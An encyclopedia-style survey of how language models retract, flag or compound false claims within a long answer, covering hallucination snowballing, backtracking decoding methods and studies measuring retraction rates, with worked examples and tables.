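# Retracting or flagging a false claim partway through a language model's answer

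## What it means to take back a claim in the middle of an answer

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large collections of text and write answers one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Many of their answers are long-form, meaning a paragraph or more. A long-form answer contains many claims, or statements that a reader could check as true or false, and some of them are false. A plausible falsehood from a language model is usually called a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked a model for Kalai's birthday, told it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

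Unlike a wrong one-word answer, a hallucination near the start of a long answer can affect what the model writes next, because the false claim is now part of the text it works from. Later sentences may repeat the claim, elaborate on it or withdraw it. Developers have worked extensively on training models to write "I don't know" instead of answering, and *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods. A model with that training may not be able to take back an answer it has already begun, so the two abilities need separate terms.

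### How a claim gets written, and why it stays

Suppose a model has the user's question and the first few words of its own answer. It computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The operator sets T, the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller, 2026) describes the next steps. The software discards the unlikely tokens, draws one of the others at random, appends it to the text, and feeds the lengthened text back into the model to get the next set of probabilities. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. A false birthplace can enter through an unlucky draw or because it has the highest score.

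For an answer of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, to a question x, the loop amounts to a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends only on the tokens before it. A city named in the second sentence therefore affects the fourth sentence, and nothing written later can change it. An answer is committed to a claim once the claim appears and all later text depends on it. Commitment doesn't depend on confidence, so an answer is just as committed to a city that the model drew at 10% probability as to one it drew at 99%.

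Engineers call this loop decoding, and ordinarily its only operation is to add a token. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, regard the inability to take tokens back as a limitation of text generation almost by definition. But the mathematics allows a second operation. *SequenceMatch* (2023) adds a backspace rather than free editing because the software stores intermediate results for each token already written. Deleting tokens from the end of the text leaves the remaining results valid, while changing a word in the middle forces the software to recompute everything after it.

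Fingscheidt and colleagues compare ordinary decoding to dictation. A person dictating a letter cannot unsay a sentence, but can hear it and then qualify it. Their example is the apostle Paul. In his first letter to the Corinthians, he thanks God that he baptized none of them except Crispus and Gaius, then adds the household of Stephanas, then admits that he cannot remember whether there were others. Someone writing by hand would probably have gone back and fixed the first sentence.

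Some models can revise what they have already written. A text diffusion model starts from a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and repeatedly revises the whole block. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked such a model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer to come before the reasoning. The leading guess in the answer position was 9, and it changed to 8 once the reasoning further down had filled in. The model can't revise a finished canvas, which becomes fixed input for the next one. Most frontier systems write left to right and can correct a claim only by adding text, unless someone builds in a way to delete.

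### One biography and its possible continuations

Take an invented person, Ilse Brandvik, a marine biologist from Tromsø in northern Norway. A user asks for a short biography and the model writes four sentences:

"Ilse Brandvik (1921–1994) was a Norwegian marine biologist. She was born in Bergen, studied in Oslo, and later mapped cold-water coral reefs along the coast. Her specimens are now in a museum in Trondheim."

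The second sentence is false. The third and fourth neither use nor mention it, so the error remains uncorrected and a reader has no reason to doubt the claim. But the model could have written a different third sentence.

| What the model does | Third sentence |
|---|---|
| Defends the error | "Some accounts give Tromsø, but they confuse her with a cousin of the same name." |
| Builds on the error | "Her childhood beside Bergen harbour gave her an early interest in the sea." |
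| Contradicts it silently | "At nineteen she left her native Tromsø to study in Oslo." |
| Flags it | "I am not certain of that birthplace, so check it against another source." |
| Retracts it | "That birthplace is wrong: she did not come from Bergen." |
| Retracts and corrects it | "That birthplace is wrong: she came from Tromsø, not Bergen." |

The defence relies on a cousin who does not exist, and the childhood by the harbour is a second falsehood based on the first. Researchers call it hallucination snowballing when a model makes further false claims to stay consistent with an earlier one. The silent contradiction is an odd case because the answer now includes the right city, and a grader who searched for "Tromsø" would find it. But the reader sees two birthplaces and no indication of which to trust.

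A retraction is a model's statement, made later in the same answer and without a request from the user, that a claim it made is wrong. A flag marks a claim as possibly wrong without withdrawing it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, define retraction similarly, as a spontaneous and immediate acknowledgement of error, whether or not the right answer follows. Requiring immediacy suits the short answers they study, but in a long biography, a retraction can come several sentences after the claim.

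Fingscheidt and colleagues came across an example of retraction without correction. They asked a small Llama model (Llama is Meta's family of openly available models) which river flows through the German city of Braunschweig. The model answered that it was the Oder, then added in the same sentence that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. It never mentioned the correct river, the Oker. One sentence from one small model can't show how often this happens, but it does show that ordinary decoding permits it. The retraction is still useful to readers, who learn that the Oder is wrong even though they don't learn which river is right.

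Correction is harder than retraction because it adds a new claim, which can also be false. A model might replace one wrong city, Bergen, with another, Bodø. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system in which a model must choose whether to maintain, retract or correct a doubtful claim. The system scores retractions and corrections separately because a correction must both identify the inaccuracy and supply a specific fact in its place. A retraction can also be a mistake, if the withdrawn claim was true. Judging a model's retractions therefore requires both retraction recall, the share of its false claims that it retracts, and retraction precision, the share of its retracted claims that were false.

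A sentence's wording doesn't reliably show whether it retracts anything. *The Value Axis* (2026) searches for phrases such as "Wait", "Actually", "Hold on" and "I made a mistake" to find changes of course in a model's working on competition mathematics. That is a reasonable filter for mathematics, but "Actually" can also simply add emphasis. In classical rhetoric, epanorthosis is the figure in which a speaker corrects himself, sometimes purely for effect. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that language models overuse it, and that a self-correction is substantive when it rests on something concrete, such as a retrieved fact or the result of a calculation. In the biography, a sentence counts as a retraction only if it withdraws the claim about Bergen.

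### Before, during and after the claim

Retraction is one of several ways a model can avoid misleading a reader about Brandvik's birthplace, and they differ in when they happen.

A model that abstains declines to answer before it makes the claim, perhaps by saying "I don't have reliable information about Ilse Brandvik". In a long answer, it can abstain partially by omitting the parts it is unsure of or stopping before them. A biography might then include her profession and dates but not her birthplace. Wen and colleagues define abstention more broadly, as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty, and they count a response that disclaims an answer and then guesses as partial abstention. Their formal scheme scores each response from 0, for answering in full, to 1, for declining altogether. This works well for a question with one answer, but the score doesn't record where in an answer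 the model abstains, so it cannot distinguish a biography that never names a city from one that names Bergen and withdraws it two sentences later.

A model hedges as it writes the claim. "She was probably born in Bergen" lowers the stated confidence, and "she was born on the Norwegian coast" lowers the precision, which in Brandvik's case makes the sentence true. Kalai and colleagues give a similar pair, a bluffed "September 30" and the safer "Sometime in autumn". Unlike a flag, a hedge is part of the claim from the start. Hedging also differs from abstention because the claim still appears in the answer, and later sentences depend on it as they would on an unhedged claim.

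The flag and the retraction come after the claim, within the same answer. Prompted self-correction comes later, in a new turn, after the user or a piece of software asks something like "Are you sure?" or asks the model to review its work. Much of the research on self-correction concerns this prompted kind. Yang and Jia set it aside because a user who doesn't suspect an error may never ask.

Once a model has made a claim, it has more than the question to work with, because it can check the claim against whatever else it has learned. Zhang and colleagues, who work on harmful text rather than false text, propose that it may be easier to judge an answer once some of it exists than to prevent a bad one in advance. They also observe that a model that has begun an unsafe answer tends to continue it. Both points apply to false claims, so writing one may make the error easier to recognise but also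 make the model more likely to continue it. A model trained to abstain has practised deciding from the question alone, without a false sentence of its own already in the answer.

### Where a correction can appear

A correction can appear in the visible text, in hidden reasoning before the answer, as a deletion, or in a note at the end. What the reader sees depends on where the correction appears and how the text is delivered. OpenAI's *Streaming responses*, a guide for developers, explains that by default the service generates the entire output before sending it. With streaming, an application can show the beginning while the model is still producing the rest. The guide warns that partial text may be harder to evaluate, and that moderation scores, which rate text for harmful content, arrive only after the full output.

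The reader sees the false birthplace and then the sentence that withdraws it. The two appear together if the answer arrives whole, but if it streams, the reader sees only the wrong city for a few seconds and may stop reading before the correction. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system in which a very small model writes the opening words and a larger one continues, so the larger model sometimes has to continue from an error the user has already read. By default, it corrects the error in a single sentence that begins with "Correction:". An alternative is to move to the right answer in at most twelve words, as a fluent speaker might. The error and the correction both stay in the text, so every later sentence depends on both.

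Many current models write out hidden reasoning, also known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Providers often keep it separate from the answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, for instance, lists requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in the response text as one ground for refusal, and points developers to a separate structured form. If the model writes "Bergen" in its reasoning, rejects it there, and opens the visible answer with "Tromsø", the reader sees a pause and then a biography with no retraction in it. Yang and Jia note that reasoning models retract often, with phrases like "Wait, no", but also run through alternative answers redundantly. They limit their study to standard models, with a view to cases where users want a fast answer. Hidden reasoning cannot remove a false claim once it has appeared in the visible answer.

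Ordinary decoding has no way to delete text. Zhang and colleagues train a model to produce a special reset token, at which the software drops everything written so far and the model starts again. The discarded text stays in the model's input, where it may help the second attempt, but it never reaches the user. In the biography, this would discard the correct first sentence along with the wrong second one. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) notes that a full reset is wasteful when the problem occurs far into a text, and describes removing a set number of preceding tokens instead. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) uses special tokens to mark the start and end of a passage for editing, which would allow the model to remove only "Bergen". All three methods were designed for harmful text, but they could also be used for false text.

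If the software holds the answer back until it is complete, the reader never sees a deleted claim and only waits longer. If the answer is streamed, the reader may already have seen the claim and may remember it after it is removed from the screen. Anthropic's service has a comparable problem when an automatic classifier halts an answer that breaks its usage policies. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows that the partial answer remains in the response, next to a code giving the reason it stopped. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer.

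A note at the end flags the wrong birthplace in the second sentence but leaves the biography itself unchanged. If the model writes the note unprompted, as the last lines of its answer, the note is a late retraction. Separate software can also add one. Prasad and colleagues distinguish corrections that their system inserts into the running text from those it saves for later viewing. Saved corrections never enter the text that the model is continuing, so sentences three and four still depend on Bergen. A reader of a streamed answer may have copied the birthplace long before the note appears.

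### Tools for studying and changing retraction

To study what a model does after a false claim, researchers need to know where the false claim is. They can control this by prefilling, which means writing the first part of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Yang and Jia, for example, ask for a politician born in New York City, start the answer with "Hillary Clinton", who was born in Chicago, and examine what comes next. Prefilling works with both injected errors, which the experimenters devise, and own errors, which the model generates. Yang and Jia use own errors, first collecting wrong answers from the model they are testing and then prefilling its answers with them. A related comparison places the same error in either the user's turn or the model's turn. The self-correction blind spot is the relative drop in correction when the error is in the model's own turn rather than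 the user's.

Other methods use the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token as the model processes text. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some property, such as "this statement is true", from those activations. A truth probe's reading just after a claim is called the model's internal belief, a technical term that implies nothing about a mind. It can differ from the answer the model gives when asked the question separately. In steering, researchers change the activations and observe the effect. Yang and Jia replace the activation h at the end of an answer with h + αv or h − αv, where v is the average activation after correct answers minus the average after incorrect ones, and α sets the strength of the change.

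Training changes the model itself. Supervised fine-tuning further trains a model to imitate example answers, which might include biographies that name a wrong city and then withdraw it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a person, another model, or a probe, as in the system of Prasad and colleagues.

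## How one false claim leads to others

The sentence about Ilse Brandvik's childhood beside Bergen harbour was false because an earlier sentence had placed her in Bergen. A biography could also contain ten false claims because the model has little reliable information about the person and would have got each one wrong regardless of the others. A reader can't tell from the text which of these happened, but an early retraction prevents later errors only if the first false claim helped to cause them.

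### False reasons for a false answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of hallucination snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (this Zhang is not the author of the reset-token method). They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions and put them to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and to GPT-4. In the first set, they asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. In the second, they asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given university. In the third, they listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asked whether a series of them led from one city to another. The correct answer in these two sets was always no. A model that answered wrongly would have to invent something specific to support its answer, such as a factorisation, a senator or a flight.

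The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. Most of these answers were wrong, with average accuracy of 16.6% for GPT-4 and 39.87% for ChatGPT, and every wrong answer came with a justification.

When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is actually 9685. In a separate session, without its first answer in the input, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. So it could check the division, but it had already written "No", and an explanation consistent with that answer needed a factor.

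Zhang and colleagues repeated this check for every wrong answer. They extracted the supporting claim, asked the same model about it in a new session, and counted a snowballed hallucination whenever the model rejected its own claim.

| Question set | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: claim later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: claim later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 339 | 125 (36.9%) | 374 | 346 (92.5%) |
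| Senators | 153 | 98 (64.1%) | 435 | 323 (74.3%) |
| Flights | 410 | 396 (96.6%) | 442 | 417 (94.3%) |

In the published averages, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false supporting claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The original table gives 68.6% for ChatGPT on the senator questions, but 98 out of 153 is 64.1%, which lowers its average to 66%. The 2024 conference version of *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* adds an open model, LLaMA2-70B-chat, which rejected 94%.

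These rejection rates probably overstate somewhat how well the models recognize their own false claims. In the primes set, the correct reply to every follow-up question is "no", so a model that tended to say no to any question about divisibility would score well without doing any arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues report no matching set of true claims to test for this tendency. ChatGPT evidently didn't have it, since it rejected only 37% of its false factors, but the tendency could explain part of GPT-4's 92.5%.

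Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing when a model states its answer before its reasons and the question needs more computation than the model can do while producing one token. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If some standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, that is too little computation to test whether large numbers are prime or to trace routes through large networks. The model must then sometimes give a wrong answer in its first token, and it goes on to explain that answer. The theory doesn't cover the senator questions, which require a search through remembered people, but the models behaved similarly on them.

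Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question makes the model write out some working before it answers. ChatGPT's average error rate fell from 60% to 9%, GPT-4's fell from 83% to 4%, and neither model made any mistakes on the senator questions. But nearly all of the remaining errors were snowballed. GPT-4 gave 58 wrong answers and rejected the supporting claim in 55 of them. The models no longer committed to yes or no at the start, but they still committed to each step of their working. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when there were only two. To make up the third, it invented a flight to city C, then chose that flight as the next leg of the route.

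Raising the temperature made little difference. According to the 2024 version, beam search, a decoding method that keeps several candidate continuations and picks the most probable, also made little difference. Zhang and colleagues suspected that snowballing also occurs in open-ended prose, where a prompt can't anticipate each mistake, but they did not test this. As another remedy, they proposed training models on examples of backtracking.

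Both models were superseded long ago, and many newer ones reason before they answer, so the error rates don't describe current systems. The experiment is also weak evidence about obscure facts, because the models could often check its questions in a separate session. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 wrong answers from three models and asked each model separately for the first fact it had got wrong. The models gave the right answer on only 2 of the 111. Supplying a missing fact is harder than rejecting a false one, so the two results are compatible, but they suggest different origins for the first error. GPT-4 could have found that 9677 was prime with more working, but more working would not help a model that has no information about Brandvik's birthplace.

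### Error rates at the start and end of a long answer

Longer answers contain more false claims even when no claim affects another. If each claim is independently true with probability p, an answer of n claims is entirely true with probability pⁿ. At 95% per claim, a biography of 30 claims has a 21% chance of containing no errors. Errors snowball only if earlier false claims make later claims more likely to be false.

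Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how error rates change within long answers. The single-author preprint covers three families of open models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), all run without hidden reasoning. The questions came from three collections: biographies, open-domain topics, and subjects that real users had raised with chatbots. Claude, Anthropic's model, divided the answers into claims and checked them, usually by searching the web. Chakrabarti then fitted a regression to estimate the chance of a false claim at each point in an answer, allowing for some answers being harder than others.

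The table shows results for Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, on the open-domain questions. The first and last columns are Chakrabarti's, and the middle two are calculated from them.

| Model size (parameters) | False claims at the start | False claims at the end | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 13.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 48.5% |
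| 4 billion | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 86.6% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 96.6% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 82.1% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 152.8% |

Every model makes more errors towards the end. The largest model is the most accurate at both the start and the end, although Chakrabarti concludes from the relative rise in errors that bigger models are less reliable. The largest model's relative rise is large mainly because it starts with so few errors. In percentage points, the rise is greatest for the 4-billion-parameter model and somewhat smaller for the three larger ones.

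Dividing by the starting rate has an even stronger effect on the headline claim that degradation grows up to 39-fold with model size. That figure comes from the biographies, where the relative rise in false claims goes from 5.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 229.6% in the 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller model starts with 90.1% false claims, so its rate could rise by at most 11% in relative terms before every claim was false. The data show that accuracy still declines within an answer in larger models, but not that larger models make more false claims than smaller ones.

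The decline in accuracy over a long answer may have a cause other than earlier errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people at different lengths. The share of true claims fell from about 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of this decline to what they call facts exhaustion, in which the model uses its more reliable facts first and then fills the remaining space with doubtful ones.

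To test that explanation, they compared 400 words on one part of someone's life with 200 words on each of two parts, keeping the topics and total length the same. Splitting the space between early life and personal life raised accuracy from 82.49% to 85.35%, and other pairs of topics gave similar gains. The amount of preceding text made little difference. A fixed-length section on a person's career was 92.50% accurate after about 100 words on early life and 92.26% after about 400. Running out of reliable facts could therefore produce a pattern like the one in Chakrabarti's table even if no false claim led to another.

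### Whether false claims cluster

If false claims lead to further false claims, they should tend to appear next to each other. Chakrabarti measures this with a relative risk:

relative risk = P(false | previous claim false) / P(false | previous claim true)

For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 65% of claims were false when the previous claim was false, compared with 23% when it was true. This is a relative risk of 2.85, where 1 would mean that a claim is equally likely to be false in either case. But pooling answers about different people can raise the relative risk even when no false claim influences another, because nearly all the claims may be false in an answer about an obscure person and true in an answer about a famous one.

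To control for this, Chakrabarti kept only mixed answers, which contain at least one true and one false claim. In these, the 8-billion-parameter model's claims were false 50% of the time after a false claim and 29% of the time after a true one, a relative risk of about 1.7 (0.50 / 0.29). In the main text, Chakrabarti reports that relative risk rises with model size from 1.08 to 1.71, while the error rate after a true claim falls from 0.74 to 0.29. According to the appendix, all four numbers come from the mixed answers.

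Here too, the smallest model has little room to get worse. After a true claim, its next claim is already false 74% of the time, so its relative risk can't exceed 1.35. Odds, the chance that a claim is false divided by the chance that it is true, have no such ceiling. A false claim multiplies the odds that the next claim is false by about 1.4 in the smallest model, and by 2.3, 2.3 and 2.4 in the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Most of the increase in this multiplier with size occurs between the two smallest models.

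Restricting the analysis to mixed answers also leaves much of the confounding by topic, because a mixed answer can still be mostly true or mostly false. Suppose half of the answers concern familiar subjects, with 12% of their claims false, half concern obscure subjects, with 58% false, and no claim affects any other. Then 50% of the claims that follow a false claim will be false, because most false claims occur in the obscure answers, compared with 27% of the claims that follow a true one. That gives a relative risk of about 1.9 without any snowballing.

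The gap between 12% and 58% is realistic, because it corresponds to answers about one standard deviation above and below the average, using the spread that Chakrabarti's regression estimates for the 8-billion-parameter model. Dropping answers that are wholly true or wholly false narrows the spread, so this arithmetic doesn't prove that topic explains the whole result. But it does mean that a relative risk of 1.7 in mixed answers is weak evidence that one false claim causes the next.

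Zhao and colleagues used a measure that handles this problem better. They scored each claim in a biography 0 if true and 1 if false, subtracted the biography's average from each score, and calculated how strongly each claim correlated with the ones after it. Subtracting the average prevents an obscure subject from producing a correlation by itself. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero between claims further apart.

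Zhao and colleagues call this effect weak and short-lived. When errors are rare, however, a correlation of 0.1 can correspond to a fairly large relative risk. If 9% of claims are false overall, that correlation means that roughly 18% are false after a false claim and 8% after a true one, a relative risk of about 2.2. The two papers' results on neighbouring claims therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest. But neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence. If a model invents a film role and gives it a year, a checker may count two false claims from a single bad guess. The lack of correlation at longer distances is evidence against the idea that an early error usually leads to errors throughout the rest of a biography.

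### An intervention on the model's choice of tokens

Chakrabarti also proposes a mechanism, based on how much a model disagrees with a larger one. Let p_M(x) be the probability that the model gives to a possible next token x, and let p_O(x) be the probability from the larger model, which Chakrabarti calls the oracle. The disagreement is:

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

δ is positive for tokens to which the model gives a higher probability than the oracle does. Suppose the model is about to name Brandvik's birthplace and gives Bergen and Tromsø 50% each, while the oracle gives them 10% and 90%. With natural logarithms, δ is 1.61 for Bergen and −0.59 for Tromsø.

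The average of δ over the tokens the model might draw is the bias. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The variance of δ is what Chakrabarti calls risk. The average squared disagreement is the sum of the two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

In the example, the bias is 0.51 and the variance is 1.21, so the squared disagreement is 0.51² + 1.21 = 1.47. Most of it is variance, because the result depends heavily on which token the model draws. Tromsø would match the oracle, but Bergen commits the answer to a city to which the oracle gave a low probability. Chakrabarti describes this as turning risk into bias. Variance made up 31% of the squared disagreement in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 14-billion-parameter one.

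After the first false claim in an answer, the standard deviation of δ takes three to five tokens to fall halfway back, while the model's own uncertainty subsides within about one token. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation settles at 0.82, compared with 0.75 before the error. A claim takes up roughly 30 tokens in the Qwen3 answers, so much of the extra risk is gone by the time the model reaches its next claim. The extra risk is therefore a less convincing explanation for a chain of errors.

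Chakrabarti tested the mechanism by reducing the variance as the model wrote. The oracle ran alongside the model, and the software stepped in whenever the model gave unusually little probability to the oracle's preferred token. For a couple of tokens, it replaced the model's probabilities with

q(x) ∝ p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

where μ is the original average of δ. The squared term lowers the probability of tokens whose disagreement is far from the average, and λ controls by how much. The software then sets ν to keep the average at μ, so that the variance falls while the bias stays the same.

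In six models from three families, this reduced the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. The answers stayed the same length and the number of claims changed by less than 10%, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. But the samples were small, with about 20 answers for each Qwen3 and OLMo model. Chakrabarti also picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and presents the reductions as an upper limit, not as what a usable method would achieve.

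Increasing the variance instead brought no improvement in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which suggests that disturbing the text alone isn't enough. The two Llama models lack this comparison because a software limit turned the intended increase into a decrease. Excluding the Llama models, the reductions range from 35% to 63%.

Even so, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of one false claim on the next. The software intervened wherever the two models disagreed strongly enough, so it could have prevented new errors that had nothing to do with earlier ones. The oracle may also have supplied knowledge that the smaller model lacked. Because the bias is fixed, the software can't simply move probability to the token the oracle rates most likely, but the oracle still determines when to intervene, and its probabilities determine which candidates become less likely. An oracle that had learned about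 Brandvik would flag the birthplace as a point of disagreement, which the smaller model can't do by itself.

A second version of the experiment comes closer to testing propagation. Chakrabarti took answers with two consecutive false claims and reduced the variance only in the gap between them. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. But Chakrabarti had selected answers in which the second claim was false, so any change that made the model draw that claim again was likely to lower the error rate from 100%. With the intervention, 61% to 67% of the 8-billion model's second claims were still false, compared with 50% of the claims that follow a false one in that model's ordinary mixed answers. Drawing the second claim again without reducing the variance might have worked as well.

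### Experiments that plant or replace an error

A more direct way to test for propagation is to change an early claim and check the accuracy of what follows. Zhao and colleagues altered the first sentence of each GPT-4o biography, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942, to July 14, 1943. They then had the model write the rest from either the original sentence or the altered one. The accuracy of the second sentence fell only slightly with the alteration, from 92.01% to 91.50%. Everything after the first sentence was 90.79% accurate with the original and 91.17% accurate with the altered version.

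This experiment provides the strongest evidence against snowballing in ordinary prose, and the topic-difficulty objection doesn't apply because both versions concern the same people. But few later facts depend on an actor's exact date of birth, so the model can list the same films either way. A false profession or nationality would constrain the rest of the biography more, and the published averages don't separate such changes from altered dates. The experiment also covers only one model, whose reliable information about many of the subjects may have outweighed the error.

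Sadi and colleagues found a much larger effect in their 111 wrong answers. When they replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing it with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. If those errors had come simply from building on a falsehood, the second falsehood should have produced them too. The wording of the first error may instead have led the model into particular false details, which any replacement would disrupt.

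Errors may spread partly because of how models use earlier text. Transformers use attention, which lets each new token draw on any earlier one. Sadi and colleagues compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models, which instead compress earlier text into a running summary. Both families were trained on the same data. The researchers planted false statements, such as the wrong capital for a country, among true ones and then asked the models about them. In the longer passages, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model repeated the planted falsehood 96.4% of the time, compared with 29.4% for its Mamba counterpart. Attention models usually repeated falsehoods even about facts they had answered correctly without the passage. However, the worked examples in the prompt told the models to answer only from the text, so repeating a false statement was partly a matter of following instructions. The falsehoods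 were also in the input rather than in the models' own answers.

Tasks with exact answers give clearer evidence that one error leads to others. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They rewrote the model's earlier replies to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

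Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models handled long conversations better when the history was correct, but even models with more than 200 billion parameters made more mistakes when the history contained errors. Topic difficulty can't explain this, because the task was the same throughout and the experimenters chose the errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most probable way will follow poor arithmetic with more poor arithmetic. This differs from the snowballing in the 9677 example, because a mistake in one sum is no reason to make another in the next.

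Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, reached a similar conclusion with long outputs that have exactly one correct form, such as the product of two matrices. They edited individual entries as the model wrote to separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of length, and found both. The effect of length was bounded. The effect of errors depended mainly on how much of the whole preceding text was correct, and less on whether the most recent part was. In Zhao and colleagues' biographies, by contrast, a false claim was related only to its immediate neighbour. This may be because a biography moves from one kind of fact to another, whereas each entry in a matrix resembles the last.

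Similar effects appear when a model sees a complete failed attempt at a problem. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the input lowered performance by 10% to 20%. The new attempts tended to have errors with the same structure as the old ones. The effect persisted even when the model was told that an attempt was wrong or successfully checked it itself. Some of the effect might therefore remain after a retraction, because the false text stays in the input. However, the study used whole solutions, and the effect of a single withdrawn sentence could be much smaller.

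Hidden reasoning seems to help in at least one setting. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept the same accuracy in Sinha and colleagues' task even when every earlier reply was wrong. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier totals, which may be why the errors had no effect. This may not carry over to a biography, where the false claim is part of the answer the model is still writing and later sentences have to fit with it.

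An error inside the reasoning can still spread. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), experimenters corrupted one step of a solution that the model had originally got right, then made the model continue from there. Another model judged that 27.8% of the continuations carried the error through to a wrong answer, 26.9% openly corrected it, and 45.3% reached the right answer without mentioning the false step. A simpler rule-based count put the share carrying the error through to a wrong answer at 43.0%.

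## How often models take back false claims unprompted

Researchers have tested models on inserted errors and on errors the models made themselves. When experimenters insert an error into one step of a model's correct solution, the model openly corrects it in roughly a quarter of cases. That rate may not apply to the model's own errors, because the gap in knowledge that caused an error can also keep the model from noticing it.

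### Wrong answers that a model can refute

Yang and Jia needed questions that models often get wrong despite having the relevant facts. In one of their sets, the model must name a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a writer born in Oran, Algeria. In the other, it must name the famous child of a given parent, which is harder for models than naming the parent of a famous person.

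The researchers sampled answers from each model and then asked it about those answers separately. For example, if the model had named Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, they asked it where Hillary Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's reply contradicted the original question, as "Chicago" would in this case, and a correct answer only if the model passed every check. They then placed each answer at the start of the model's turn and let the model continue. It could stop, elaborate, or withdraw the name.

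A larger model, Llama3.3-70B, judged whether each continuation withdrew the answer, and it agreed with human readers on 77 of 80 examples. Its instructions define retraction fairly loosely. In one worked example, a model names Guus Hiddink as a football manager born in Sydney, then adds that he was born in Melbourne, "near Sydney". The instructions count this as a retraction, although it is closer to an unacknowledged contradiction (and Hiddink was born in the Netherlands).

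Two formulas summarise the results:

retraction recall = wrong answers retracted / all wrong answers

retraction precision = wrong answers retracted / all answers retracted

The percentages in the table below come from Yang and Jia. The counts are calculated from those percentages and the sizes of the test sets, assuming that each set is split evenly between wrong and correct answers. The exceptions are the sets in the last two rows, which contain 1,000 wrong answers each.

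| Model | Question gives | Wrong answers retracted | Recall | Correct answers retracted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | Profession and birthplace | 155 of 601 | 25.8% | 17 of 601 | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Profession and birthplace | 60 of 536 | 11.2% | 8 of 536 | 88.2% |
| Olmo2-7B | Profession and birthplace | 83 of 630 | 13.2% | 1 of 630 | 98.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Parent | 61 of 413 | 14.8% | 18 of 413 | 77.2% |
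| Qwen2.5-7B | Parent | 29 of 1,000 | 2.9% | 1 of 142 | 96.7% |
| Olmo2-7B | Parent | 15 of 1,000 | 1.5% | 2 of 209 | 88.2% |

In the first row, Llama3.1-8B failed to retract 446 wrong answers, all of which it had contradicted when asked separately. It retracted only 17 correct answers.

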